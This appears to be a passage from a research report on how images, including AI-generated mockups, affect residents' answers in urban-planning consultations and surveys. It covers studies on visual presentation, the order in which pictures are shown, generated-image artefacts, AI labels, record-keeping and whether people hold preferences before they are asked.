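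Pictures can also change the total people are willing to pay. Netusil, Dissanayake and colleagues (2023), in *Does presentation matter?*, asked residents of Portland, Oregon, about a programme to put plants on roofs. One version of the survey had high-quality still images in the introduction and on the cards that people chose between, and the other had only text. People who saw the images were willing to pay significantly more. Among those who knew little about green roofs, willingness to pay was over three times as high with images as with text alone.

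*Valuing the public benefits of green roofs* (Netusil, Lavelle and colleagues, 2022) valued a one-year programme at $202 to $442 per household, or $54 million to $117 million for the city. An error half that size would change the outcome of most cost-benefit calculations.

The threefold gap has two possible explanations. A photograph may correct a mistaken idea of the product. Someone who has never seen a green roof may picture a few weeds on tar paper, in which case the text group's answers were the misleading ones. Alternatively, a flattering picture may have the most influence on people who know little about a product, since the anchoring experiments found that their stated prices are the easiest to shift with an arbitrary number. Both explanations predict a larger effect among the uninformed, so comparing text with one set of good pictures can't distinguish them.

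*Visual representations in a choice experiment* (Guilfoos, Trandafir and colleagues, 2023) reports a more troubling result from an experiment about the future of a local dam. Still images raised willingness to pay for every way of modifying the dam, compared with keeping it as it was, but video lowered it for most of them. Video also changed the order of preference, with people willing to pay more to maintain the dam than to remove it.

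That weakens the case for asking people which option they prefer instead of how much they want. The case rested on the stable rankings in the experiment with wine and keyboards. Rankings may be less reliable when the options are as different as a dam and a free-flowing river, and when what varies is how people see them.

Not every comparison finds an effect. In *Anchoring on Visual Cues in a Stated Preference Survey*, Parsons and Yan (2020) review this research and list studies of neighbourhoods and housing developments where visuals made no appreciable difference. They also list a landscape study whose researchers found some differences but concluded that the results were not substantially different overall, and mention a housing study in which people who had pictures spent less time on the text. They see no consistent pattern, which seems right, since "adding pictures" can mean a vague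 sketch of something familiar or a beautiful rendering of something people have never seen.

*Respondent Processing of Images in Web Surveys* reports two eye-tracking studies in which fewer than half of respondents looked at the images in a survey. The images changed the answers of respondents who looked at them for at least 60 milliseconds, but not of those who never looked. The average across all respondents therefore understates the effect on those who looked. This probably matters less for mockups, which tend to fill a screen or a wall and to be the subject of the question.

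### A cooling symbol in Vienna

Schneider and Zawadzki (2025) show in *Urban heat mitigation* that a small change can alter people's survey answers. In 2022 they surveyed 2,194 residents of Vienna, of whom 1,983 gave valid responses, about programmes to add greenery to streets and buildings. Each person made six choices about programmes that differed in the amount of greenery, the amount of street furniture, and the size of a compulsory payment, which ranged from €12 to €72 a year.

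All respondents first read that greenery cools its surroundings. A third of them then got plain cards showing the features as small pictograms. Another third got the same cards with a cooling symbol added to the greenery pictograms. The remaining third got cards that listed cooling as a separate feature in its own row, which described the effect as slight, moderate or significant and gave a figure in degrees. The table shows the average yearly willingness to pay for programmes of three sizes.

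| Greenery | Plain cards | Cooling symbol | Cooling as a separate feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | €18.98 | €44.29 | €25.75 |
| Frequent | €27.73 | €48.24 | €32.78 |
| Everywhere | €30.22 | €49.68 | €38.37 |

The symbol more than doubled the figure for the smallest programme. The estimates are rough, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The 90 per cent interval for that programme was about €9 to €32 on the plain cards and €18 to €80 with the symbol, and only some of the differences between individual features were statistically significant.

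The amount of greenery also mattered less to people who saw the symbol. Going from scattered greenery to greenery everywhere raised willingness to pay by 59 per cent on the plain cards but by only 12 per cent on the cards with the symbol. People who saw the symbol seem to have valued the idea of cooling more than the amount of greenery. A city could conclude from such answers that residents want a greening programme, but would learn very little about how large to make it.

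Part of the increase came from the denominator, which is the weight people gave to cost. Schneider and Zawadzki estimated from their model that a euro typically carried less than half as much weight for people who saw the symbol as it did on the plain cards. That difference alone would be enough to double every figure in the column.

All the respondents had already read about cooling, so the symbol only reminded them of it as they chose. Schneider and Zawadzki think respondents undervalued the greenery on the plain cards because, without a prompt, they did not connect plants with lower temperatures. That is plausible, but the plain cards also left out pollen, fallen leaves and lost parking, and a symbol for any of those might have moved the answers the other way. A leafy mockup that shows people sitting happily in the shade gives a similar reminder of cooling.

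### The buildings next door

Most pictures of a proposal contain things that are not part of it, such as the buildings on either side. Pietrzak and Mendelberg (2025), in *Political Architecture*, measured how much such surroundings matter in two surveys of adults in the 30 largest American metropolitan areas, with 1,252 people in the combined analysis. Each person rated eight proposed apartment buildings of two, four, five or ten storeys, in a modern or a traditional style. Roughly half saw each building in a street of traditional buildings, and the others saw the identical building with nothing around it. Each person read the same text about parking, rents and affordable flats for all eight buildings, with rents adjusted to their metropolitan area.

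When buildings were shown with nothing around them, shorter ones got more support than taller ones, and style made no difference, although the researchers had predicted that people would prefer traditional buildings. When the street was added, support rose by 4.3 percentage points for buildings that matched their neighbours in both height and style, fell by 4.2 points for those that matched in neither, and stayed about the same for those that matched in only one. In the street, people even preferred a five-storey building that fitted in over a four-storey one that did not, so they objected to taller buildings partly because those buildings did not match their neighbours.

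A mismatch also made people 7 points more likely to say they would attend a meeting or write to an elected official about the building, and 13 points more likely if they voted often in local elections. A good fit had no such effect. A consultation meeting may therefore attract more people annoyed by a mismatched picture than people pleased by a matching one.

In the second survey, respondents chose between a five-storey traditional building and a ten-storey modern one. Showing the street made them 12 points more likely to choose the traditional building, which fitted in with its surroundings. Pietrzak and Mendelberg then offered $500,000 in community benefits with the modern building. Support for the traditional one fell by 18 points among those who saw the street, yet 58 per cent of them still chose it. People will therefore give something up for a building that fits, so the preference is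 more than a passing reaction to a picture.

When an image shows the real neighbouring buildings, any change in support they cause is a response to the actual site. A generator working from a text prompt invents those buildings. If it puts a modern block in a row of brick terraces that don't exist, the block could lose about four points of support for clashing with them, and the planner would record this as an opinion about the block. Starting from a photograph of the site avoids the problem as long as the inpainting doesn't alter the neighbouring buildings.

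### Which picture comes first

Parsons and Yan ran the most direct test so far of whether seeing one picture of a proposal affects people's answers about the next. In 2015 they surveyed 1,725 people who visited beaches on the east coast of the United States. Each person saw computer simulations of the same 100-turbine wind farm at near, middle and far distances from the shore, in random order. After each simulation, respondents said whether the turbines would have made a past beach trip better or worse, and whether they would have gone elsewhere.

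The researchers had two competing predictions about how the order of the pictures would affect people's reactions. The first picture might influence reactions to later ones, so people who first saw faint turbines on the horizon would stay relaxed when the turbines came closer. That would resemble anchoring, where later answers are pulled towards earlier ones. Or people might compare each picture with the one before, so close turbines would look even worse after distant ones.

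The table gives the percentage who would have cancelled their trip minus the percentage who would have sought the turbines out, adjusted for how certain they were.

| Distance from shore | Seen first | Seen last |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 miles | 19.7 | 35.0 |
| 5 miles | 17.7 | 25.3 |
| 7.5 miles | 7.7 | 15.3 |
| 12.5 miles | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| 15 miles | 3.3 | −0.9 |
| 20 miles | −0.2 | −3.2 |

People judged turbines against those they had already seen. When they had seen more distant turbines first, net cancellations at 2.5 miles rose from about 20 to 35 per cent. Distant turbines looked slightly better after near ones, but this effect was much weaker and may have been due to chance. Parsons and Yan attribute the difference to loss aversion, since turbines moving closer feel like a loss.

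The result held up in a second survey, in which 559 visitors to a university open day looked through booklets of simulated photographs. At 2.5 miles, 35 per cent of those whose booklets ran from near to far would have cancelled, compared with 58 per cent of those whose booklets ran from far to near. The order mattered even though respondents were free to look through all of the pages before answering.

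Parsons and Yan call this anchoring, but the answers moved away from the earlier picture, which is the opposite of anchoring in the strict sense. Answers moved away from the red triangle in the same way in the study of distances between cities. The effect also occurred only when the pictures were part of the same question. At the start of the internet survey, people had seen a wind farm at one of two distances to check that their screens could display it, and this had no effect on their later answers.

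Parsons and Yan recommend relying on the answer to the first picture, because no earlier picture has influenced it. There is also a case for the later answers, since someone who has seen the turbines at 15 miles knows they could go there and may reasonably object more strongly to 2.5 miles. The thermostat experiment had a similar ambiguity. Whichever answer a city prefers, it should randomise the order and report it. If a facilitator always shows the lavish version of a park first, the affordable version will probably get less support than it would alone.

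### Choice experiments with generated pictures

Drawing the pictures used to be the expensive part of a visual choice experiment. Ready and Shr's four visual features have 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 combinations, so showing each one from three views at three housing densities would take 972 pictures. Researchers have started making the pictures with image generators, which can produce that many in an afternoon.

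In *Between pause and pulse*, Chan, Lai and colleagues (2026) used generated photorealistic pictures to ask 150 people in Hong Kong about street experiments such as pocket parks, outdoor dining and bike lanes. From 1,200 choices, they conclude that people liked seating and greenery, resisted bike lanes, and disliked even small delays to their journeys. The aversion to delays suggests that people still considered practical drawbacks despite the attractive pictures. But Chan and colleagues report no comparison with a text-only group, so their results cannot show how much of the liking for greenery came from the pictures. Judging by the green-infrastructure study, the pictures may have made greenery count somewhat more in people's choices.

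*From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) introduces free software that automatically generates images of the options in a survey. The researcher lists the features and writes a basic prompt, and the program adds each option's features and sends the result to an image model. Brauner tested it in a survey of 55 people about care robots. The software can present the options as a table, written scenarios or pictures, so a researcher could use it to run a split-sample comparison quite cheaply.

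In the picture mode of Brauner's program, respondents see only images and click on the one they prefer. A price is hard to show in a picture, so this mode is poorly suited to estimating willingness to pay. The images also differ in details the model made up, as well as in the features under study. The program saves every prompt and image, so other people can at least check for such details afterwards.

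### Can any of these experiments show anchoring?

None of these experiments can show that a picture acts as an anchor, because none included a test like the hypothetical one with 10 and 50 trees. When a picture has a larger effect than plain text, the cause could be anchoring, but it could equally be new information, a reminder, or the pleasure of looking at a nice street.

There also appears to be no published experiment that randomly showed people favourable or unfavourable generated images of the same proposal. The rival pictures of San Francisco that people posted in 2026 would have been ideal for one. The closest experiments are those with the wind-farm simulations and the visuals of the dam, but neither was about generated images.

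| Study | What the researchers varied | Can it show anchoring? |
|---|---|---|
| Dubey and colleagues | Text, cartoons or favourable generated pictures | No, because all the generated pictures favoured the bill |
| Shr and colleagues | Text, images or both | No, it compares formats |
| Netusil and colleagues | Text with or without images | No, it compares formats |
| Guilfoos and colleagues | Still images or video | No, but it shows that visuals can push in opposite directions |
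| Schneider and Zawadzki | A cooling symbol, a separate cooling feature or neither | No, the symbol shows no amount |
| Pietrzak and Mendelberg | The same building with or without its surroundings | No, people rated their support and did not name a height |
| Parsons and Yan | The order of near and far wind farms | Partly: it could have shown a pull towards the first picture, and found the reverse |
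| Chan and colleagues | Features within generated street pictures | No, it reports no comparison group |
| Brauner | Features within generated pictures of robots | No, everyone saw pictures |

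## Separating anchoring from information

A picture of a planned park can raise residents' ratings of it for several reasons, some reassuring to the city and others worrying. It may show residents something true about the proposal, such as the width of the path. It may anchor their judgement to a detail that nobody has decided, such as the number of trees the software happened to draw. Or it may make the park attractive through sunshine, a flattering angle and a polished finish, without giving any information about it.

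A change in preference is welcome when it comes from information, because residents who know the width of the path can judge the park better. If it comes from an arbitrary detail or from presentation, it mostly reflects the picture, and a different picture might have produced a different answer. All three can affect one person within a few seconds, so asking people why they changed their minds is unlikely to identify the cause, and an experiment that changes one thing at a time is more likely to do so.

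### A test for each cause

To test for information, the city varies a feature that both pictures show accurately. It can do this when it is considering two real plans, say one with 10 trees and one with 50. Each group sees a picture of one plan and is told that the number of trees in it is correct. If support differs, people are responding to a true difference between the plans. Two more groups can be told the number of trees without seeing a picture. If the words change support as much as the pictures did, the pictures' effect was probably information that a sentence could have conveyed.

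To test whether an arbitrary detail anchors people's answers, the city can use the same two pictures with different instructions. It tells everyone that nobody has decided how many trees to plant and that the software picked the number shown, then asks how many they want. The number shown now carries no information, so any remaining gap between the groups is anchoring in the strict sense.

Running the test with and without that notice also shows how much of the effect comes from people taking the number as a hint about the city's plans. In the invented street-tree example, the groups that saw 10 and 50 trees wanted medians of 18 and 30, an anchoring index of 0.30. Suppose the medians are 22 and 26 when people know the number is undecided. The gap shrinks from 12 trees to 4 and the index falls to 0.10, so two thirds of the original effect came from people taking the number as a hint.

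This works only if respondents read and understand the notice, so the city should ask them afterwards whether anyone has decided on the number of trees. It should still report the results for everyone, because excluding people who answer wrongly could make the two groups less comparable. The same design works for a bench that is wooden in one picture and steel in the other, although a difference between the groups' preferences would then be a default effect or fixation rather than anchoring.

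To test the effect of presentation, the city keeps the design the same and varies only the light, the weather, the camera angle or the finish of the drawing. Designers may object that atmosphere is part of their proposal, and sometimes it is. A workable rule is to count as presentation whatever the city cannot build, such as the sunset behind a plaza, and to treat the lamps that make the plaza feel warm at night as part of the design.

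### The sunny park and the overcast park

In another invented example, a city randomly divides residents into three groups and asks them to rate the same park design from 1 to 10. The average rating is 5.0 among people who read a description, 6.4 among people who see an image of the park on a sunny day, and 5.4 among people who see an image of it under an overcast sky.

The two pictures show the same design, so the 1.0-point gap between them comes from how the design was presented. If the city had shown only the sunny picture, it would have reported that the picture raised support by 1.4 points, without being able to tell that most of this depended on the weather in the picture. The car-free streets experiment has this problem because every generated picture in it was favourable.

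Ratings average 5.9 with the pictures, 0.9 higher than with the text. Some of that gain may come from information, since both pictures show where the path runs and how much shade there is, but it does not prove that people learned anything. They may enjoy looking at pictures, or the description may have been dull. Some of the gain may also come from an arbitrary detail that the model invented and both pictures share, such as an attractive bench. Even an overcast picture can make a park look better than it is by leaving out the litter.

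The 0.9 gain over text also depends on giving the two pictures equal weight. If four days in five are overcast in this city, a fairer average is 0.8 × 5.4 + 0.2 × 6.4 = 5.6, and the gain falls to 0.6.

A fourth group could read a longer description that states everything the pictures show about the design. If this group's average were 5.6, information that can be put into words would be enough to explain 0.6 of the 0.9 points. The other 0.3 could come from information that is hard to put into words, such as how enclosed the park feels, or from the pleasure of looking at the picture, and no comparison among these groups would show which.

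Such tests need more people than most workshops have, so they belong in surveys. If answers vary as much as they did in the car-free streets experiment, the city needs about 150 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1.0-point gap, and about 600 for a 0.5-point gap.

### How generated pictures spoil the test

An image generator asked to change only the weather in a picture of the park, from sunny to overcast, may also move the path, thin out the trees and add a puddle. Any difference in responses to the two pictures would then mix the effects of presentation and of changes to the design.

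*A Methodological Framework for AI-Assisted Image Stimulus Design*, a 2026 conference paper, addresses this problem in survey experiments. It reports that models introduce subtle, hard-to-spot variation each time they generate an image, changing features the researcher meant to hold fixed. Existing pictures taken from a database also vary in unintended ways. The paper proposes generating or finding one base image and then editing only the feature under study, for example by inpainting. This approach substantially reduced the unintended differences.

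Some unintended changes to an image result from the request itself. *Beyond Text* (Pessin and Munger, 2026) used generated pictures of kitchens and living rooms to study how Americans judge housework. Its 2,994 respondents each saw five rooms, which varied in tidiness, in who had made the mess and in whether the furnishings suggested high or low social status. When the researchers first asked Google's Gemini for two living rooms that differed only in status, the low-status room came out much darker and had a different layout. If respondents had called that room messier, the researchers could not have told whether they were reacting to the furniture or the darkness.

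Pessin and Munger dealt with this by adding detail to the prompt each time they found an unwanted difference. They then had three language models score the rooms from 1 to 10 for messiness, social status and the likelihood that a child lived there, and regenerated images whose scores were off target. This is sensible and inexpensive, but none of the three scores measures brightness or layout, so the automated check would not have caught the original fault, which the researchers found by looking at the images. A planner who asks for a "budget" and a "premium" version of the same park should also look for unintended differences, because the budget version may show worse weather.

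An edit confined to its target area can still change more than one thing that matters to people. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used inpainting to remove pedestrians and vehicles from street photographs of Dongguan, China, and kept 720 pairs in which the edit looked convincing. Forty students and staff in geographic information science rated scenes from 1 to 5 with and without the people and traffic, at least three days apart. The raters did not know that the scenes came in pairs.

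| Quality | Original photograph | People and vehicles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Vibrancy | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| Beauty | 2.59 | 2.74 |
| Safety | 2.79 | 2.89 |
| Wealth | 2.93 | 2.84 |
| Boredom | 2.86 | 2.94 |
| Depression | 2.43 | 2.43 |

The evidence that vibrancy fell is convincing, because the fall was statistically significant in 213 of the 720 scenes and vibrancy rose significantly in only 10. For the other qualities, between 9 and 14 per cent of scenes changed significantly. Wei and colleagues used a lenient threshold that about 10 per cent of scenes would pass by chance, so those totals are weak evidence on their own. Beauty probably did rise, though, because 84 of its significant changes were upward and only 13 were downward.

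The study removed pedestrians and vehicles together, so its results cannot show which of them mattered. Participants may have rated the streets less lively because the people were gone and more beautiful because the cars were gone, or removing the cars may have caused both changes. The edit also replaced the cars with the model's guess at what was behind them. Participants rated what the streets were like and did not say which they preferred, but the lesson also applies to mockups. An image generator that happens to leave out parked cars may make a street look prettier and less lively, whatever the proposal is.

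### Close matches and varied pictures

Ben-Michael and Branson (2026) explain in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* that researchers cannot make a perfect comparison by showing people the same image with and without a feature such as trees, because a version without the trees is a different picture. Researchers can only compare pictures that are alike in other respects, and they have to decide which respects matter.

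Carefully editing a single base image gives closely matched pictures, but the result concerns only one bench in one park, seen from one viewpoint at one time of day. Using a large and varied set of pictures gives a result about benches more generally. However, if steel benches tend to appear with concrete and wooden ones with lawns, the experiment partly measures what people think of the surroundings.

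Ben-Michael and Branson propose a compromise in which a computer model turns each picture into a list of numbers describing its content. The researcher then sets how often respondents see each picture, so that the two sets match on average without becoming too unusual. The sets can still differ in ways the numbers don't capture. AI editing can help with the matching, but it makes mistakes. When Ben-Michael and Branson asked a language model to remove the profanity from online comments and keep everything else, about 6 per cent of the rewritten comments still contained profanity.

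They also show why using a single picture on each side can look better than it is. The estimate is precise because only the people vary, but it is likely to be badly biased if the pictures differ in other ways, and the bias will not be visible in the results.

### One picture for each option

The same problem arises in choice experiments with generated pictures. GenerativeConjoint, the program Brauner used for the survey of care robots, makes one image for each combination of features. The 55 participants made 440 choices between pairs drawn from just over 50 images. Everyone who saw a particular combination, such as a large industrial robot on tracks in a bedroom, saw the same picture.

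If that picture made the robot look odd and unfriendly, it pushed the answers of everyone who saw it in the same direction, which is a systematic error. Errors that arise because one respondent is tired and another is distracted tend to cancel out as more people take part, but a systematic error remains however many do.

The size of the problem is easy to work out for a simple rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's ratings of a park have a standard deviation of 3, and that the quirks of any one picture typically move its average rating by 0.5. If N people rate the park and m pictures are shared out equally among them, the typical error in the average is

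√(0.5² ÷ m + 3² ÷ N).

With 500 people and one picture, the error is 0.52. Recruiting 5,000 people reduces it only to 0.50, whereas giving the original 500 people ten different pictures reduces it to 0.21. A city that ignored the quirks of individual pictures would report an error of 0.13 for its 500 people and one picture, a quarter of the actual error.

Brauner suggests generating several images for each combination and assigning them to participants at random, to estimate how much the choice of image mattered. The survey did not do this. Its estimates for single features probably depend less on the choice of image than its estimates for whole robots, because each robot size, for example, appeared in many images whose quirks partly cancelled out.

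Using several images helps only with accidental quirks, though. If a model draws low-status rooms darker every time, the average of ten such rooms will be just as misleading as one of them. A researcher therefore needs both to edit the images carefully, to break the link between status and darkness, and to use several base images, so that the result doesn't depend on a single scene.

Randomly varying the picture also lets a city report how much residents' support depends on it. If ten pictures of the same park produce average ratings between 5.2 and 6.8, a wider spread than chance would explain, a single figure such as 6.0 would hide that dependence.

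### Asking before showing

Experiments like these measure the influence of pictures, but most cities running an ordinary consultation will also want to limit that influence. The simplest safeguard is to ask people what they want before they see any pictures, as the Sunnyside organisers did. If the Montréal residents had first written down what they wanted from a bench, the researchers would know how many already wanted wood.

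In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, then gave them an AI-written message about it and asked again. Support moved by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the first question, the researchers could have compared groups but not measured how far anyone's support had moved. Because everyone read a message, the 9.74 points also include any change that comes from answering the same question twice.

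First answers also make comparisons between groups more precise. If people's first and later answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first answer removes 64 per cent (0.8²) of the random variation in the later one. This improves precision as much as nearly tripling the number of respondents.

Asking residents for their views before showing them the picture is therefore a well-established way to measure change, but that does not show that it protects them from the picture's influence. It may protect them by giving them a view of their own to defend. That would also be its main drawback, since the students who priced wine and keyboards seemed to treat an early answer as a precedent, and a resident who has written "no bike lane" may stick to it after learning something that should have changed their mind. People may also invent an answer because the form has a space for one. A city can check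 whether asking first affects later answers by asking a randomly chosen half of the residents only after they have seen the picture.

### Opposed pictures and contrary reasons

Showing people both an attractive and an unattractive picture of the same design should make them less likely to mistake either for an accurate view of the park. The thermostat experiment suggests that alternatives make people more critical, but it compared different designs. Showing both pictures is therefore a reasonable but untested safeguard.

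Adding an opposing picture requires someone to decide what counts as the opposite of a sunny park, and an organiser who wants the park built can choose a weak contrast, such as the same scene with one cloud. The order matters as well, as it did with the wind turbines. Showing both pictures side by side avoids a fixed order, but the city can then no longer measure the effect of each picture alone. Randomly giving each person one of the two pictures keeps that measurement but does not protect anyone from anchoring, although the average answer will not depend entirely on one picture.

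Considering the opposite is a related technique that needs no extra picture. Before answering, people list reasons why the value in front of them might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that a numerical anchor, in this case a suggested price, had less effect on car experts' valuations when the experts first gave reasons against it. The technique follows from selective accessibility, but it could work for other reasons if that theory is wrong.

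A facilitator could ask, "Why might fifty trees be too many here?" This takes a minute or two and would probably work best for amounts people have noticed. It is less likely to counter the picture's effect on mood, because listing the drawbacks of a park does not make the sunshine in the picture less pleasant. It can also overcorrect, since a resident who spends two minutes thinking about leaves and blocked gutters may end up wanting fewer trees than they would have without either the picture or the exercise. The facilitator should therefore ask for reasons on both sides.

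### Rough drawings

A rough drawing is less polished than a photorealistic picture and leaves more of the scene undecided, so it should reduce presentation effects and contain fewer arbitrary details. The evidence for this is partial. Simple cartoons raised support for car-free streets less than photorealistic pictures did, and in other research, rough examples led designers to more varied ideas.

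Rough images also leave out information. If a sketch omits the kerb, a wheelchair user cannot tell whether there is one. Presenting early ideas as sketches and nearly final designs as detailed renderings would match the level of detail to how much the city has decided.

Drawings can also make a proposal look more appealing than it is. Brauner had the robots drawn in ink, but the prompt asked for light, friendly and warm colours and described the person receiving care as relaxed. Participants rated the clarity of the options at 4.75 out of 5 and their ability to imagine the technology in their own lives at 3.98. Nobody saw photorealistic robots, so the survey can't show what effect, if any, the drawing style had. A city that chooses sketches should still test versions with less flattering details, such as grey skies.

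### Labels that say AI made the picture

Labels have far more experimental evidence behind them than the other safeguards, mostly because worries about misinformation have prompted research on them. People need help recognising generated images. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas showed 104 German-speaking adults a mix of real photographs and generated pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors. The participants recognised the generated pictures 64 per cent of the time overall, but only 29 per cent when the model was FLUX.1-dev.

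A label makes people doubt that a picture is genuine. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Labels of various kinds lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. A label saying only that AI had generated the image lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations in the first experiment, and it did not noticeably change whether people said they would share the post in either experiment.

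People sometimes rely on a picture even when they doubt it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which people watched a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or a moral lapse. In one experiment, participants rated a man's guilt on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with a warning that the video was fake, and −0.29 when noise covered the confession. The warning therefore removed a little over 60 per cent of the video's effect. The confession influenced even people who believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky caution that the man and the crime were fictional, so some participants may have treated the video as a clue within the story.

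These results concern whether something really happened, which is seldom the question in a consultation. Residents who look at a picture of a proposed park already know that the park does not exist. Telling them that AI made the picture does not correct a mistaken belief about that, or tell them whether the path will be three metres wide.

The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is closer to consultation because it measured support for policies. Before reading a message, people were told that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about the author. More than nine in ten of those given a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far the message shifted their support. The shift differed by 0.11 points between the AI label and no label, with a 95 per cent interval from about −1.7 to 2.0, so the AI label is unlikely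 to have removed more than about a fifth of the 9.74-point effect. A plain AI label on a picture could still reduce its influence more, because these messages were text and calling the model an expert may have offset any distrust.

Labelling some images as AI-generated can make unlabelled ones seem more authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts each, half of them with generated or altered images. Labels made those images seem less authentic by about 0.27 standard deviations. People who had seen some labels also found unlabelled images more authentic, by about a fifth as much. If a meeting includes a labelled AI picture and an architect's unlabelled rendering, residents may trust the rendering slightly more than they should, although it can be just as flattering.

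A label can also introduce its own bias. According to *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, people preferred AI-generated artworks to similar human ones when neither had a label, whereas earlier research had mostly found that people liked art less when they thought a computer had made it. If labels affect mockups in the same way, a label might lower support for a park because some residents dislike AI. The label would then reduce the picture's average effect without making anyone's answer better evidence about the park.

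Cities in the European Union may have to label AI-generated images of proposed designs. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required people to disclose that deepfake images are AI-generated. Dezeen's *Realistic AI architectural renderings must be labelled under EU AI Act* quotes the lawyer Szymon Sieniewicz, who thinks that realistic pictures of unbuilt buildings are likely to count as deepfakes. The label would have to appear by the time a viewer first sees the picture. The law firm Bird & Bird notes that under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, a deepfake must resemble an existing person, object, place, entity or event and falsely appear authentic. A design placed onto a photograph of a real square seems more likely to meet that test than an invented plaza.

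### Labels that say what is undecided

A consultation label would be more useful if it listed the parts of the picture that the city has not decided. The Montréal team's watermark partly did this, but none of the labelling experiments above tested this kind of notice. The best evidence for it is indirect and comes from the Amsterdam wine experiment, where a price people set by rolling dice had no detectable effect on their valuations. If people discount a number once they can see it is arbitrary, the label "the software chose the number of trees" should work better than "AI-generated".

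A notice on the image has to distinguish what the city has decided from what it hasn't. A general line such as "for illustration only" covers the whole picture, so a resident who believes it will discount accurate information along with the arbitrary details. It also lets an organiser benefit from an attractive picture without committing to anything in it. Marking the decided and undecided parts separately takes more work, and a street scene has too many details to list, but a planner could mark the few that affect cost, access or safety and ask residents about those directly.

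### Prompts, seeds and rejected pictures

English and Welsh planning procedure already requires some record-keeping. In *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*, the Planning Inspectorate tells people to say when they have used AI to create or substantially change material they submit in a planning case. The Inspectorate first published the guidance in September 2024 and updated it in February 2026, according to the RICS Land Journal. In a version quoted by Local Government Lawyer, people are also asked to say which tools they used and what information the AI based its content on.

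A log for consultation images should include the model, settings, prompts and seeds. It should also include the images themselves, because nobody can regenerate them once the model is unavailable.

A log lets someone check later whether "wooden bench" appeared in a prompt before or after a wooden bench appeared in a picture, though it doesn't help the resident looking at the picture. The log should also include rejected pictures. If an organiser generates forty pictures of a park and shows only the prettiest, no label reveals that choice, but an outsider could see it from the saved files.

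Storing the prompt log costs almost nothing, but publishing it can compromise residents' privacy. Their prompts can mention a disability, a religion or a fear of a particular street corner, and in a group of five it is easy to guess who wrote what. The city should ask for consent before the session and remove identifying details before it publishes the log.

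## Whether there is a prior preference to distort

Protecting residents from a picture's influence makes most sense if they already have preferences for it to distort. A resident who has never thought about benches may have none. A sceptic could argue from this that answers people give after seeing a generated mockup are worthless as evidence of what they want:

1. A valid answer reports a preference that the person held before the question.
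2. An answer that varies with an arbitrary picture does not report such a preference.
3. So answers that vary with an arbitrary picture are invalid.

Validity is how well an answer measures what the city thinks it measures, which here is what residents want. The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are doubtful.

The claim about varying answers is easier to fault, because a resident's answer can vary with the picture and still mostly reflect what they wanted beforehand. For example, someone who has long wanted about 20 trees might ask for 18 after seeing a sparse picture and 24 after seeing a leafy one.

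A gap between groups also does not show how many people the picture affected. If the picture raises the average rating by one point, it may have moved everyone by one point, or one person in five by five points. In the second case, the other four people's answers are as valid as they would have been without the picture. This leaves only the weaker claim that an answer becomes less valid the more it depends on an arbitrary picture.

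The premise that residents have preferences before the meeting is harder to assess. If they mostly have none, a planner who tries to subtract the picture's effect has no earlier preference to recover.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Economists have traditionally assumed that people have preferences and that any sensible way of asking will reveal the same ones. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tested this assumption with pairs of bets in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*.

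| Bet | Chance of winning | Amount to win | Amount to lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

The expected value is the average result of playing the bet many times. For the long shot, it is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

In the largest experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and gave the lowest price at which they would sell it. If choices and prices express the same preference, people should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 students (73 per cent) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

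Carelessness can't explain this, because it would produce reversals in both directions, and 83 per cent of the students never chose the long shot and then priced the safe bet higher. The students weren't indifferent either, since they rated their preferences as just as strong when they later reversed them as when they didn't.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust down too little, which favours the $16 bet. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the chance of winning. This is close to the insufficient-adjustment account of anchoring, except that the anchor is part of the bet.

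The reversals persisted when real money was at stake. In a smaller experiment, 14 students made each choice and set each price three times, then played the bets on a roulette wheel. Six always reversed and five sometimes did. One of the students, whose answers appear in Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview transcript, chose a safe bet over a long shot all three times, though their expected values were nearly equal, at 386 and 385 points. He priced the safe bet at 400 each time, but priced the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550.

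Such answers expose him to what economists call a money pump. He buys the long shot for 550 points, swaps it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and sells that for 400. He is now 150 points poorer and owns neither bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

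The bets are the more worrying result for a planner, because they show that the form of the question can change how people rank the options. Rankings hardly moved in the experiment with wine and keyboards. A city that asks residents to choose between two parks, and then asks what they would pay for each, might get opposite rankings even if it shows no one a picture.

### Architecture or archaeology

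Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering a question rather than retrieving them from memory. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if different ways of asking lead people to rank the same options differently.

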